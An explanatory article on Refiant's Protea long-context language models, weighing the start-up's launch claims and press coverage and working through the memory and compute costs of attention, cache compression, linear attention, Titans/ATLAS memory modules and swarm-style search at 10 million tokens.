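# Refiant's Protea: the South African start-up's 10-million-token AI models

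## What Refiant launched in July 2026

Protea is a set of three large language models that Refiant, a start-up with South African roots, released on 8 July 2026. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and continue it one small piece at a time. Refiant's selling point is how much text Protea can take in. The company says the largest version accepts 10 million tokens at once, or about 7.5 million English words or 15,000 pages.

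Input size matters because a model can use only what it learned in training and the text it is given. If an archive of contracts is too big for the model, the user has to split it into pieces, or search it first and submit only the parts that look relevant. Refiant presents Protea as a way to submit the whole archive instead.

### Tokens, windows, weights and attention

A token is the unit of text a language model reads. A short, common English word is usually one token, while a long or rare word breaks into several. On average a token is about three quarters of an English word, the same ratio Refiant uses to convert 10 million tokens into 7.5 million words. Languages that are scarce in training data, such as isiZulu, usually take more tokens per word, so the same number of tokens covers fewer pages.

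The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting the prompt, the model's answer and any earlier exchanges in the conversation. Journalists often call the window a memory, as in TechCabal's *South Africa-founded startup launches AI model with 10 million-token memory*, but its contents last for only one request. The user, or the software they use, has to supply the text again for the next request.

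Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model usually has billions of them, and their count is the standard measure of its size. They hold what the model has learned in general, such as grammar, facts and how computer code works, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

Google's *What is a long context window?* illustrates the difference between a model's weights and its context window with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and a single grammar manual. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model could not translate into Kalamang from its weights alone. Google reported that with the manual and some sample sentences in its context window, the model translated from English to Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

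Attention is the step in which a model scores earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one. Suppose a contract defines "the Supplier" on page 3 and next uses the phrase on page 900. When the model reaches page 900, the definition should score high, so that its meaning carries over. In the standard design, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so long inputs require a lot of computation, and the definition on page 3 has to stand out from everything in between.

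### The announcement

*Refiant releases Protea, a suite of long-context AI models* (The Green Sheet, 2026) contains the full text of Refiant's press release. It lists three versions, with context windows of one million, five million and 10 million tokens. By the company's ratio, the smallest holds about 750,000 words and the middle one 3.75 million. All three went live the same day at refiant.ai, free, with no waitlist or approval process. Mathew Haswell, one of the founders, said that customers "need models they can test, break and build with". Refiant also describes the series as "open and live". The announcement mentions access only through the company's website, although "open" in AI often means that anyone can download the weights.

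Refiant says the largest window would hold up to five years of one person's email or Slack messages, or 20 to 30 years of their documents and reports. The email or Slack estimate works out at roughly 4,000 words for every day of the year, which is high but plausible for an office worker who receives long threads. As plain text, 7.5 million words would take up about 40 megabytes, less than many slide presentations. The file would be easy to store or upload, although having a model attend to that much text is difficult.

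Beyond capacity, Refiant's release claims that Protea can process "in a single pass, with full fidelity" collections that people previously had to break apart. It also says Protea "successfully tackles" the problem researchers call "lost in the middle", in which models tend to miss facts far from both the start and the end of their input. The release describes Protea as "the first product of its kind to ship to production at this scale" and says competitors had only made promises. Viroshan Naicker, the chief executive, made this last point more mildly, saying that people had talked about long-context AI for over a year but that it "hasn't really been commercially available".

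Some of these claims are easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone with a large enough file can test whether the website accepts 10 million tokens. Full fidelity is much harder to establish, because the tester needs questions whose answers are at known places throughout the text, and enough of them to show that correct answers weren't luck.

Refiant says it also has an internal prototype with a window of 100 million tokens, ten times the size of the largest version on offer, and that it is still exploring how to benchmark the prototype and turn it into a product. Engineers often build a system before settling on how to measure it, but until it is measured, the prototype is weak evidence that the model can do more than accept that much text.

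Refiant called the launch the first phase of a three-stage roadmap and promised further announcements over the following three months, by about 8 October 2026. TechCabal interpreted the stages as three product releases, with Protea as the first. The press release is vaguer and does not say what the second and third stages would contain. News and web searches up to early December 2026 found no second or third stage, no technical documentation and no independent user test of Protea, though an unpublicized update on the company's own site might not have appeared in the results.

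The press coverage of the launch adds little independent evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) attributes the main claims to the company in the text, but hardly does so in the headline. Gibson (2026), in *SA's Refiant debuts long-context AI models*, repeats most of the press release nearly word for word and without attribution. TechCabal is the most careful of the three, adding "according to the company" or a similar phrase to most of the claims. None of the three outlets reports having tried the model, and the statements they share in effect come from a single press release.

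### The company

Naicker, Haswell and Siddharth Gutta founded Refiant in 2025. Naicker is a mathematician with a doctorate from the University of Johannesburg who spent six years as a lecturer before going into industry, according to the short biography in American Banker's *Viroshan Naicker*. Refiant's release associates the team with "quantum mathematics". Naicker has a background in quantum computing, but his dissertation was in graph theory, the mathematical study of networks, according to the introduction to Thinking on Paper's interview with him, *Quantum Computing Crash Course*. He has also worked as a technology consultant.

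The other two founders come from finance and from the business side of technology companies. VoLo Earth Ventures, Refiant's lead investor, names Gutta as chief technology officer and Haswell as chief operating officer in *why we invested in refiant ai*, and adds that the three founders had worked together on earlier ventures. These biographies mention no experience building large language models. Refiant has since hired people with more technical backgrounds, including an engineer who had worked with NASA, a doctoral researcher from Cambridge and a former Google Cloud architect, according to *AI Startup Refiant Raises $5M to Slash Energy Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethical Marketing News' repost of the company's April funding announcement.

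That funding was a $5 million seed round led by VoLo Earth, a climate technology fund. Refiant announced it on 9 April 2026, three months before Protea. At that point its business was compression. TechCabal's *South Africa-founded Refiant AI raises $5 million to build leaner AI models* describes this as cutting down existing AI models and retraining them so that they keep their performance on smaller machines. Refiant's main demonstration was a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that ran on a laptop. The company says this result helped it secure the investment and research partnerships with Imperial College London and with University College London's Sargent Centre for Process Systems Engineering, which studies the design and running of industrial processes. Refiant does not specify in the July release what the partners are working on.

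In April, Refiant's pitch was about energy. Gutta called AI's growing energy footprint one of the most urgent problems in the climate field, and Haswell argued that companies should not have to choose between using AI and meeting their energy targets. The company's July announcement focused on capacity and didn't mention energy or climate. The change is smaller than it looks, because the same idea about efficiency can support both pitches, and SiliconANGLE's *Refiant raises $5M to refine AI models with 'nature-inspired' energy efficiency* (2026) already listed longer context windows among the company's next steps. If reading more text takes only a little more computation, a company can save electricity on inputs of ordinary length or use the saving to process very long ones.

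The July release is datelined California and does not mention South Africa. Journalists supplied the "South African" label. TechCabal, which covers African technology, writes "South Africa-founded", and Gibson, at the South African site IT-Online, writes "South African start-up". ImpactAlpha's *VoLo Earth Ventures backs Refiant AI to curb AI energy usage* describes the company as based in both the United States and South Africa. That description fits the rest of the record best: the chief executive has a Johannesburg doctorate, the lead investor is American, and SiliconANGLE's report uses the name "Refiant Inc.", whose suffix suggests an American legal entity. The models share a name with South Africa's national flower, the king protea.

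Most other South African work on language models aims to serve languages that the large laboratories neglect. MzansiLM covers South African languages, and *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes MORENA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Vambo AI built from scratch for 12 African languages, including isiZulu, isiXhosa and Setswana. Refiant instead competes on input length, for business customers anywhere, and its launch material makes no claim about any particular language.

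### What the launch material leaves out

Refiant's announcement does not include Protea's parameter count, base model, benchmark scores or the price if free access ends.

The parameter count would help an outsider estimate what hardware the models need, and so whether Refiant can afford to keep serving them. A base model is an existing model that a company adapts instead of training its own from scratch. An adapted open model seems the likelier origin for Protea, though this is a guess, because the young company had until then reworked other companies' models and $5 million is very little for training a capable model from scratch. Protea's origin matters to customers because an adapted model inherits much of its general ability, and often its licence terms, from the original.

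The lack of scores matters most for the claim about the lost middle. Researchers have standard tests for that problem. The simplest is the needle test, in which the tester hides a fact in a long text and asks the model for it. Refiant could have shown the results by the fact's position and the text's length in a half-page chart.

Providers have tended to charge extra for very long prompts. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI raised its rates for GPT-5.4 above 272,000 tokens and Google raised its rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000. Anthropic had just dropped its premium for windows of up to one million tokens, which he called a surprise (Willison, 2026). A prompt that fills Protea's largest window is ten times as long as that one-million-token limit. Customers can't learn from a free trial whether filling the window every day would make business sense.

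### The argument behind the launch

Refiant wants businesses to give Protea their archives whole instead of cutting them up. The company does not lay out its reasoning step by step, but the case for doing this depends on five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. A context window of 10 million tokens is affordable. With standard attention, ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens. VoLo Earth names this quadratic growth as the central problem of today's models. Unless a developer finds a way around it, free access to 10 million tokens is a subsidy that somebody will eventually stop paying.

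2. Refiant's method delivers such a window. The company says that it borrows from evolutionary search and from the behaviour of swarms, and VoLo Earth describes a system that directs computation to where it matters most. The investor's energy test stopped at one million tokens, a tenth of the largest window on offer. Cheap long windows may well be possible by some other route than this one.

3. The model uses the whole input. A context window limits what goes in, and an answer can still draw on a small part of it. If Protea overlooks most of what it receives, the user gets an answer that appears to rest on 15,000 pages and in fact rests on a few hundred, with no easy way to notice.

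4. No rival ships anything comparable. Refiant's own wording wavers here. "One of the largest ever made publicly available" leaves room for an equal or a bigger window elsewhere, and "the first product of its kind" does not. The premise affects whom a customer should buy from, and has no bearing on whether Protea works.

5. A single reading beats working through fragments. Refiant treats splitting and searching as makeshifts that people put up with for lack of a large enough window. But a good search that hands the model twenty relevant pages may be cheaper than a reading of all 15,000, and it may be more accurate as well. In that case Protea could do everything its makers say and most customers would still have little reason to fill the window.

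## What it takes for a model to read 10 million tokens

Whether a 10-million-token window is practical depends mostly on attention. The rest of the model does the same amount of computation for every token, regardless of its position, so ten times as much text takes ten times as much computation. Attention does more computation per token as the text grows, and it needs a growing record of the earlier text.

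GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that Refiant shrank to run on a laptop, is a good worked example because its dimensions are public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers, the stages that every token passes through in turn. The model is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks in each layer, here 4 of 128, so only 5.1 billion parameters are active for any one token. The model's official window is 131,072 tokens, so the figures below for longer inputs describe a hypothetical version with the same internals and a longer window. Protea may be built quite differently, but the example gives a sense of scale and a baseline for judging methods said to need fewer resources.

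### Attention step by step

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. In every layer, attention multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To search the earlier text, the model compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. When a key matches, the model retrieves the information in the corresponding value. In the contract example, the query from "the Supplier" on page 900 should match the key from the definition on page 3, whose value contains the company's identity.

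The measure of a match is the dot product: multiply the query and the key number by number and add up the results. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, write the output for token i as follows, with j running over all tokens from the first up to i itself:

yᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) vⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of the vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then converts the scores into weights. The exponential makes every score positive and exaggerates the differences between them, and dividing each exponential by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. If three tokens score 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and they get about 94%, 5% and 2% of the weight. The output is the weighted average of the values.

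Because the weights always add up to 1, a longer text makes it harder for one token to stand out. Suppose the definition on page 3 has the highest score and all the other tokens tie. To get half the weight, it needs a lead of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, against 1,000 other tokens, and about 16.1 against 10 million. The required lead grows slowly, but a model trained on short texts has never had to produce one that large.

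A layer runs many copies of this process, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. GPT-OSS-120B has 64 query heads in each layer, and each head uses vectors of 64 numbers. Eight query heads share each set of keys and values, so each layer has only 8 key-value heads.

### The key-value cache

A token's keys and values depend only on the token and the text before it, so they stay the same as the model reads on. The software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the whole prompt again for every word of its answer.

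In each layer, GPT-OSS-120B stores one key and one value per token for each of 8 heads. Each key or value has 64 numbers, which makes 1,024 numbers per layer, or 2,048 bytes at 16 bits per number. Half of the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens and can discard everything older. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, in *gptoss 120b*, lists these layers as strictly alternating with full-attention layers, so 18 layers must keep the keys and values for every token. Together they store 36,864 bytes, or about 37 kilobytes, per token.

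That comes to 37 GB at one million tokens and about 370 GB at 10 million. At 10 million tokens, the cache is some nine thousand times as large as the plain text, which takes up 40 MB. The 18 windowed layers together need less than 5 MB, whatever the length of the input.

The cache has to sit in fast memory next to the processor because the model reads it constantly. NVIDIA's B200, a widely used data-centre processor, has 180 GB of such memory. The weights of GPT-OSS-120B take up about 65 GB, which leaves room for a cache of roughly three million tokens. A full window of 10 million tokens would need three B200s for memory alone. NVIDIA sells B200s in servers of eight, with 1,440 GB in total. One server could hold three full windows, so with standard attention a provider would need a server for every three simultaneous users with full windows.

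### The work of reading a prompt

In a full-attention layer, each head compares every token's query with the key of every earlier token, so a prompt of N tokens gives about N²/2 pairs. For 10 million tokens, that is about 50 trillion pairs per head in each of these layers.

For each pair of tokens, one attention head does 64 multiplications and 64 additions to compute the score, and as many again to add the weighted value to the output, making 256 operations. With 64 heads and 18 full-attention layers, each earlier token adds about 295,000 operations. Applying the weights takes about 10 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each of the 5.1 billion active parameters. Attention starts to need more operations than the weights at around the 35,000th token. At the ten-millionth, it needs 2.9 trillion, roughly 290 times as many as the weights.

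How long this takes depends on the hardware and on how well the software uses it. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, timed attention on an Nvidia B200 chip. With prompts of 32,768 tokens, the leading software, FlashAttention-4, reached 1,510 trillion operations per second, about two thirds of the chip's theoretical peak of 2,250 trillion (SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA B200*). The table applies the measured speed to GPT-OSS-120B at its official context limit and at the lengths of Protea's three context windows.

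| Prompt length (tokens) | Key-value cache | Operations for the weights | Operations for attention | Attention time on one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 4.8 GB | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 seconds |
| 1 million | 37 GB | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 million | 184 GB | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 41 minutes |
| 10 million | 369 GB | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 hours |

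The last two rows measure computing work, since the cache would not fit on one chip. Even so, 2.7 hours is probably too low. Stashuk and colleagues used heads of size 128, and those of GPT-OSS-120B are half as large. Smaller heads need less multiplication per pair but just as many exponentials, which the B200 computes comparatively slowly. In a blog post on *FlashAttention-4*, its developers identify exponentials as the main bottleneck when a B200 reads a prompt. GPT-OSS-120B could take up to about twice as long.

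Splitting the work perfectly across eight B200s in a server would cut the time from 2.7 hours to 20 minutes, though the total processor time would stay the same. Multiplying in 4-bit numbers also helps. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports up to 2.13 times the 16-bit speed. If the full speedup held here, one B200 would need about 76 minutes. But 4-bit arithmetic does not speed up the exponentials, so the full gain is unlikely with small attention heads.

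These times already assume very good software. A plain implementation would write out the complete table of scores, which at 10 million tokens would fill about 100 terabytes for a single head. FlashAttention computes exact results without storing the whole table, by working in small tiles that fit into the chip's fastest memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, reports that the original version ran two to three times as fast as a standard implementation. FlashAttention reduces memory traffic but not the number of token pairs to be scored.

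Reading one full prompt with standard attention would cost about $11, assuming a B200 rents for $4 an hour. It would also use about 4.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity, based on SemiAnalysis's figure of roughly 1.7 kilowatts for the chip's total power draw. A law firm might gladly pay that to have a model read 15,000 pages once. But the cost would soon add up for a company offering free access, and few users would wait 20 minutes for an answer to begin.

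Writing the answer is much quicker. The processors must read the whole cache for each new token. NVIDIA's eight-processor server can read 64 terabytes of memory per second, so reading 370 GB takes about 6 milliseconds, and a 500-word answer would take about four seconds at best. A provider that keeps the cache can let the user ask a second question about the same archive without the model having to read the archive again. Until the cache is deleted, it takes up a quarter of the server's memory for that one user.

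### Positions beyond the training length

More hardware alone would not give GPT-OSS-120B a window of 10 million tokens. The attention formula doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens while keeping their keys and values the same doesn't change the output. The model needs a separate signal for position, and it learns to interpret that signal only over the lengths it was trained on.

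GPT-OSS-120B uses rotary position embeddings, like most current models. The method treats the 64 numbers of a query or key as 32 pairs, each representing a point on a flat surface, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model takes the dot product of a query and a key, the two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the result only through the distance between the two tokens. The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. With the settings that SemiAnalysis lists for GPT-OSS-120B, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 650,000.

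The same settings give an original maximum of 4,096 positions. Over that distance, the slowest pair turns by about two degrees, and 14 of the 32 pairs never complete a full turn. Between two tokens 10 million positions apart, the slowest pair goes round 15 times, through angles that never occurred at the shorter length. The model has not learned what scores to give at those angles, so the results can be arbitrary.

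OpenAI extended the window with a method called YaRN. It divides the speed of the slowly turning pairs by a fixed factor, here 32, so that a distance of 131,072 tokens produces the same angles that 4,096 did before. It leaves the fastest pairs unchanged because they encode the order of neighbouring words. Reaching 10 million tokens in the same way would take a factor of about 2,400. Fitting that many positions into the same range of angles makes it harder for the model to tell distant passages apart by position. The 18 windowed layers avoid this problem because they never compare tokens more than 128 positions apart.

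Models usually need further training at the new length. Attention's computation still grows with the square of the text's length, and training adds to it because the computer must also work backwards through the attention step to find how each weight should change. This backward pass takes 2.5 times as many operations as the forward one, by the counting rule that Stashuk and colleagues use. At the speeds they measured, a single 10-million-token training text would take a B200 about ten hours. Texts that long are also rare, and training on unrelated documents strung together does little to help a model connect page 3 with page 15,000.

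### Windows and selection

The simplest way to save memory and computation is the sliding window, which half of GPT-OSS-120B's layers already use. These layers store keys and values for only the latest 128 tokens, so their cache stops growing and their computation grows linearly with the length of the text. If all 36 layers worked this way, attention over 10 million tokens would take about half a second on a B200 instead of hours.

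Windows limit how far back a model can reach. Information can travel further than one window, because each layer passes on what the layer below has gathered, but 36 layers with windows of 128 tokens reach back fewer than 5,000 tokens. The definition on page 3 would be out of reach on page 900. Model builders therefore mix windowed layers with full layers, whose computation still grows quadratically. OpenAI's alternation between the two halves the computation at 10 million tokens but doesn't change how fast it grows.

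Sparse attention keeps the whole text available but reads only part of it at each step. In the common version, called top-k, the model picks the k earlier tokens with the highest scores and ignores the rest. With k at 2,048, the ten-millionth token would use about one in 5,000 of the tokens before it. The cache does not shrink, because a later token may need any of the entries that this one skipped.

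Finding the best 2,048 tokens is itself a problem because plain top-k selection has to score every key before it can discard most of them, as Zhao and Jones (2026) point out in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*. DeepSeek's V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from late 2025, uses a small added network to score all earlier tokens with little computation, and the main attention step then reads only the best 2,048. That removes most of the arithmetic, but the computation for scoring still grows with the square of the length. If scoring took a twentieth as much computation per pair as full attention, it alone would take a B200 eight minutes at 10 million tokens.

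Grouping similar queries can remove the quadratic term. Similar queries tend to need the same keys, so a model can choose the keys once for a whole cluster. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) shows that this lowers the number of scores per head from N² to Nk, a reduction of almost 5,000 times at 10 million tokens and k of 2,048. The tests used small models, including a language model with 70 million parameters, so the method's accuracy at the scale of a commercial product is still unknown.

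Salishev and colleagues prove a limit on how much attention is lost when a model uses only the k highest-scoring tokens and ignores the other m. If the lowest score among the chosen tokens exceeds the highest score among the rest by a gap of Δ, the neglected share of attention is at most (m/k)·exp(−Δ). With k at 2,048, guaranteeing a share below 1% requires a gap of about 8.5 in a text of 100,000 tokens and about 13 in a text of 10 million. A gap that wide is plausible when one clause answers the question. When the answer depends on thousands of slightly relevant passages, as in "how did the tone of these emails change over five years?", there may be no gap at all, and selection discards real evidence. Adding a rough estimate of the neglected share can recover part of the loss. In their experiments on a small image classifier, this worked better than dropping the share, even with half as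 many keys. On a 70-million-parameter language model, the same was true only when k was 8 or less.

### Compressing the cache

Other methods shrink the cache but leave attention as it is. GPT-OSS-120B already uses one of them, in which each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of its 64 query heads had its own set, the cache at 10 million tokens would be eight times as large, or nearly 3 terabytes. But heads that share keys can specialize less.

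Quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, can also shrink the cache. Using 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 370 GB to about 92 GB, which fits on a single B200 alongside the model's weights. Rounding introduces small errors into every score, and their effect depends on the technique. *Not All Attention Is Equal* cites 8-bit attention software that rounds in blocks, which cut numerical error by a factor of 2.6 compared with a cruder 8-bit version. Some models go further by storing one short summary vector per token and reconstructing the keys and values from it when needed. The cache still grows in proportion to the text, but each token takes less memory.

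A more drastic option is to delete entries that have received little attention so far. This saves arithmetic as well as memory, because later queries are compared with fewer keys. But it assumes that the deleted entries won't matter later. If the user's question comes at the end of the prompt, the software has to choose what to delete before it processes the question, and it may delete a clause on page 4,000 that turns out to be the only relevant one.

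### A state of fixed size

Linear attention does away with the growing cache altogether. It replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a function that splits into one part for the query and one for the key. The model can then add up the contributions of all earlier tokens in advance, without knowing which query will come. In its simplest form the sum is a matrix M, which the model updates for each token and then reads out with the current query:

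Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, yₜ = Mₜqₜ

The matrix is the same size after 10 million tokens as after ten. With the head sizes of GPT-OSS-120B, matrices for all 36 layers would take up about 2.4 MB, compared with 370 GB for the cache. The work per token is also constant, so reading time grows in proportion to length. Such designs are called recurrent because each step builds on the state from the previous one.

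A state this small cannot hold everything. When the model queries M with a stored key, it gets back the right value plus interference from every other key that is not perpendicular to that one. In a space of 64 dimensions, at most 64 keys can all be perpendicular to one another. Beyond that number the stored values begin to blur, and a text of 10 million tokens far exceeds it. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni call this memory overflow. Later designs reduce the damage without enlarging the matrix, either by letting old content fade or by removing a key's previous value before writing a new one.

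Some model builders now combine the two kinds of layer. Zhao and Jones based their test models on QwenNext, a design from the Chinese company Alibaba that mixes recurrent layers with full attention, and gave some of them three recurrent layers for every full one. At that ratio, a model with the dimensions of GPT-OSS-120B would have 9 full layers out of 36, half as many as GPT-OSS-120B has. Both the cache and the reading time would fall by half, to about 185 GB and 1.4 hours at 10 million tokens. The full layers could still recover an exact detail from page 3, and they would still account for almost all of the memory and time.

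### Memory modules: Titans and ATLAS

Titans, a design from Google Research, replaces the matrix with a small neural network that learns to return the right value when given a key. For each new token, the model computes the network's squared error, ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖², and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Ordinary training uses the same procedure, but here it runs while the model is in use and changes only the small network.

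The size of each adjustment depends on what Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni call surprise. A token that the network already predicts well hardly changes it, and an unexpected one changes it a lot. Two additions make this workable. Some of the surprise carries over from one token to the next, so that the model also stores what follows a startling passage and not only its first word. And a forgetting term shrinks the old content at a rate that depends on the text. The complete rule is

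Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error, the direction in which the weights would make it worse. The other letters stand for rates that the model sets for each token: α for forgetting, η for the surprise carried over and θ for the new surprise.

Updating a network 10 million times in sequence would be slow on processors built for parallel work. Titans therefore cuts the text into chunks and computes all the updates for a chunk from the network's state at the start of that chunk. Ordinary attention, limited to a short stretch of text, handles the recent tokens, and the module supplies information from the distant ones. The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni report that the design scales to more than two million tokens. Their models had up to 760 million parameters and were trained on stretches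 of 4,000 tokens.

*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, notes that the original Titans results were hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and did not fully specify several design choices.

*ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes the module in three ways. Titans adjusts its memory for the latest token only, whereas ATLAS optimizes over a window of recent tokens, so it stores a passage rather than isolated words. ATLAS also expands each key into a longer vector by multiplying its numbers with one another, which lets the memory hold more associations before they interfere with one another. Finally, it computes the adjustments with Muon, a stronger optimization method.

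ATLAS is one of the few designs with a published result at Protea's full length. On BABILong, a test that hides the facts needed for an answer in long irrelevant text, it scored above 80% with 10 million tokens. Titans performed about as well as ATLAS up to one million tokens but dropped to about 70% at 10 million, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *10 Million Tokens of Input Context*. So a research group has shown that a model without a growing cache can answer some questions about a 10-million-token text.

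The result is narrow, partly because Behrouz, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ATLAS for BABILong, training it further on that kind of task. An archive of contracts comes with no such training material. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as GPT-OSS-120B. On a simpler needle-in-a-haystack test, without that fine-tuning, ATLAS's score dropped from 100% at 4,000 tokens to 84% at 16,000.

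The most relevant weakness for business documents is exact recall. On six tests of retrieving facts from a given text, ATLAS averaged 43.7% and a standard attention model 53.6%. The gap was widest on FDA, a test of extracting details from US Food and Drug Administration documents, where ATLAS scored 40.7% and the attention model 72.5%. Any model with a fixed-size memory has this difficulty to some degree, because it can't keep everything it reads and may lose a seemingly unimportant reference number that a later question requires.

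A larger memory would lose less, but in Titans and ATLAS every token passes through the whole module, so a module ten times the size needs about ten times as much computation. Zhao and Jones, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, avoid this with a module of 262,144 slots, of which each token uses only eight. Each slot's key combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, so about a thousand comparisons are enough to search all the slots. The test models had only about 112 million parameters before the module was added, and learned from stretches of 4,000 tokens.

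Zhao and Jones then ran needle tests with short codes in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. In models without full attention, accuracy after one reading was in many cases below 10%. A second reading lifted it above 50%, and further readings above 70%. Models with full attention learned to ignore the new module almost completely, until Zhao and Jones restricted that attention during most of the training. Rereading is reasonable for a design whose compute grows only in proportion to length. Four passes over 10 million tokens take four times as much compute as one, whereas standard attention takes sixteen times as much when the text is four times as long. But the need for several passes does not fit well with Refiant's promise of full fidelity "in a single pass".

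## What Refiant has disclosed about its method

Refiant has described its method in a few sentences, without naming any of these designs. In the July press release, carried by The Green Sheet, the company says its methods "draw on evolutionary search and swarm-style optimisation". In the April release, reposted by Ethical Marketing News, it attributes its compression results to "focusing on model weights and retraining". The only account of how the model behaves while it runs comes from the company's lead investor, VoLo Earth Ventures, which says Refiant's system "routes computation selectively" instead of treating all information as equally important, much as a bird in a flock responds only to its nearest neighbours.

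These descriptions apply to different stages. Engineers normally use evolutionary search and swarm optimisation to choose a good design from many candidates before anyone uses the model. Selective routing happens each time the model processes a token. Refiant may well do both, but they are not equally important for Protea. GPT-OSS-120B's weights take up 65 GB however long the input is, while its key-value cache would reach about 370 GB at 10 million tokens. Refiant has publicly demonstrated shrinking the weights, which does not reduce the larger cache.

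The April release compares Refiant's compression with TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that cuts memory use sixfold. The comparison obscures the difference between two different tasks, because Google designed TurboQuant mainly for the cache, while Refiant reached a similar ratio on weights.

### Search by evolution and by swarm

An engineer who wants to remove half of GPT-OSS-120B's experts with as little damage as possible cannot try every combination, because there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of the 128 experts in a single layer.

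An evolutionary search starts with a population of random candidates, each a list of experts to keep. The program runs every candidate on the same sample text and scores its predictions. It discards the worst candidates and combines the best ones. In a toy layer with eight experts and room for four, one good candidate might keep experts 1, 2, 5 and 7, and another might keep 2, 3, 5 and 8. Their offspring keeps 2 and 5, which the parents share, and draws the other two at random from 1, 3, 7 and 8. Occasionally the program swaps in an expert that neither parent had, such as 6, so that the search can reach combinations missing from the first generation. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

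In particle swarm optimisation, the best-known swarm method, the candidates move instead of breeding. Each candidate assigns every expert a score and keeps the experts with the highest scores. After each round of tests, the program changes every score by a step:

new step = w × old step + a × (own best − current) + b × (swarm's best − current)

"Own best" is the score the expert had when this candidate did best, and "swarm's best" is the expert's score in the best candidate found so far. The number w sets how much of the old step carries over, and the program draws a and b at random each time. Suppose expert 6 has a score of 0.3, its own best is 0.7, the swarm's best is 0.9 and the old step was 0.1. If w, a and b all equal 0.5, the new step is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.55, and the score rises to 0.85, which gives expert 6 a much better chance of staying in the model.

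Both methods suit yes-or-no choices, such as whether to keep or remove an expert. Ordinary training doesn't, because it reduces the error by changing numbers slightly. The drawback of both methods is that the program has to test every candidate, which usually means running the model.

Refiant says its whole compression process took four hours and needed no cloud computing. If each test took one minute, that would allow 240 tests. A search that short would need a good starting point, such as a count of how often the model uses each expert, or a quick estimate of quality that avoids running the full model. The retraining must also have been light compared with the original model's training, for which OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours on NVIDIA H100s.

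Even a full description of the search would leave most of the method unexplained, because the same evolutionary program could select which experts to drop, how many bits to give each layer, or which layers should have full attention. Those choices would produce very different models.

### A flock as an attention head

VoLo Earth's comparison with a flock can have an exact technical meaning. In October 2026, Salishev and colleagues proved that one step of a well-known flocking model is the same calculation as one attention head. In the model, which the mathematicians Motsch and Tadmor devised, each bird steers towards a weighted average of the flock's velocities, and nearer birds count for more. If a bird's influence falls with distance r as exp(−θr²), where θ sets how fast it fades, bird i gives bird j the weight

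πᵢⱼ = exp(−θ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²) ÷ Σₗ exp(−θ‖xᵢ − xₗ‖²)

Here x is a bird's position, and the sum runs over the whole flock. The squared distance expands to ‖xᵢ‖² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ + ‖xⱼ‖². The first term is the same for every j, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. That leaves a softmax over 2θxᵢ·xⱼ − θ‖xⱼ‖², which is a dot product, as in attention, with a correction for each bird j. A bird's position serves as both query and key, and its velocity is the value.

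With θ at 1, a bird with three others at distances of 1, 2 and 3 gives them about 27%, 1% and 0.01% of the weight, and gives the remaining 72% to its own velocity. Ignoring the farthest bird would hardly change its course. The nearest birds always score highest, so following only the k nearest neighbours is the same as top-k attention. Starlings appear to do this, each following a fixed number of neighbours.

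VoLo Earth's account is therefore most naturally read as describing sparse attention, an ordinary choice that DeepSeek and others already use. The analogy leaves out the difficulty of finding the closest keys, since a program has to search millions of them, while a bird can see which birds are nearby.

No evidence connects the proof to Refiant. Salishev and colleagues work at universities in Russia and Israel, and their paper appeared three months after Protea. They mention a swarm optimiser built on top-k attention as a possible next step, so combining the two ideas in Refiant's publicity is at least a current research topic.

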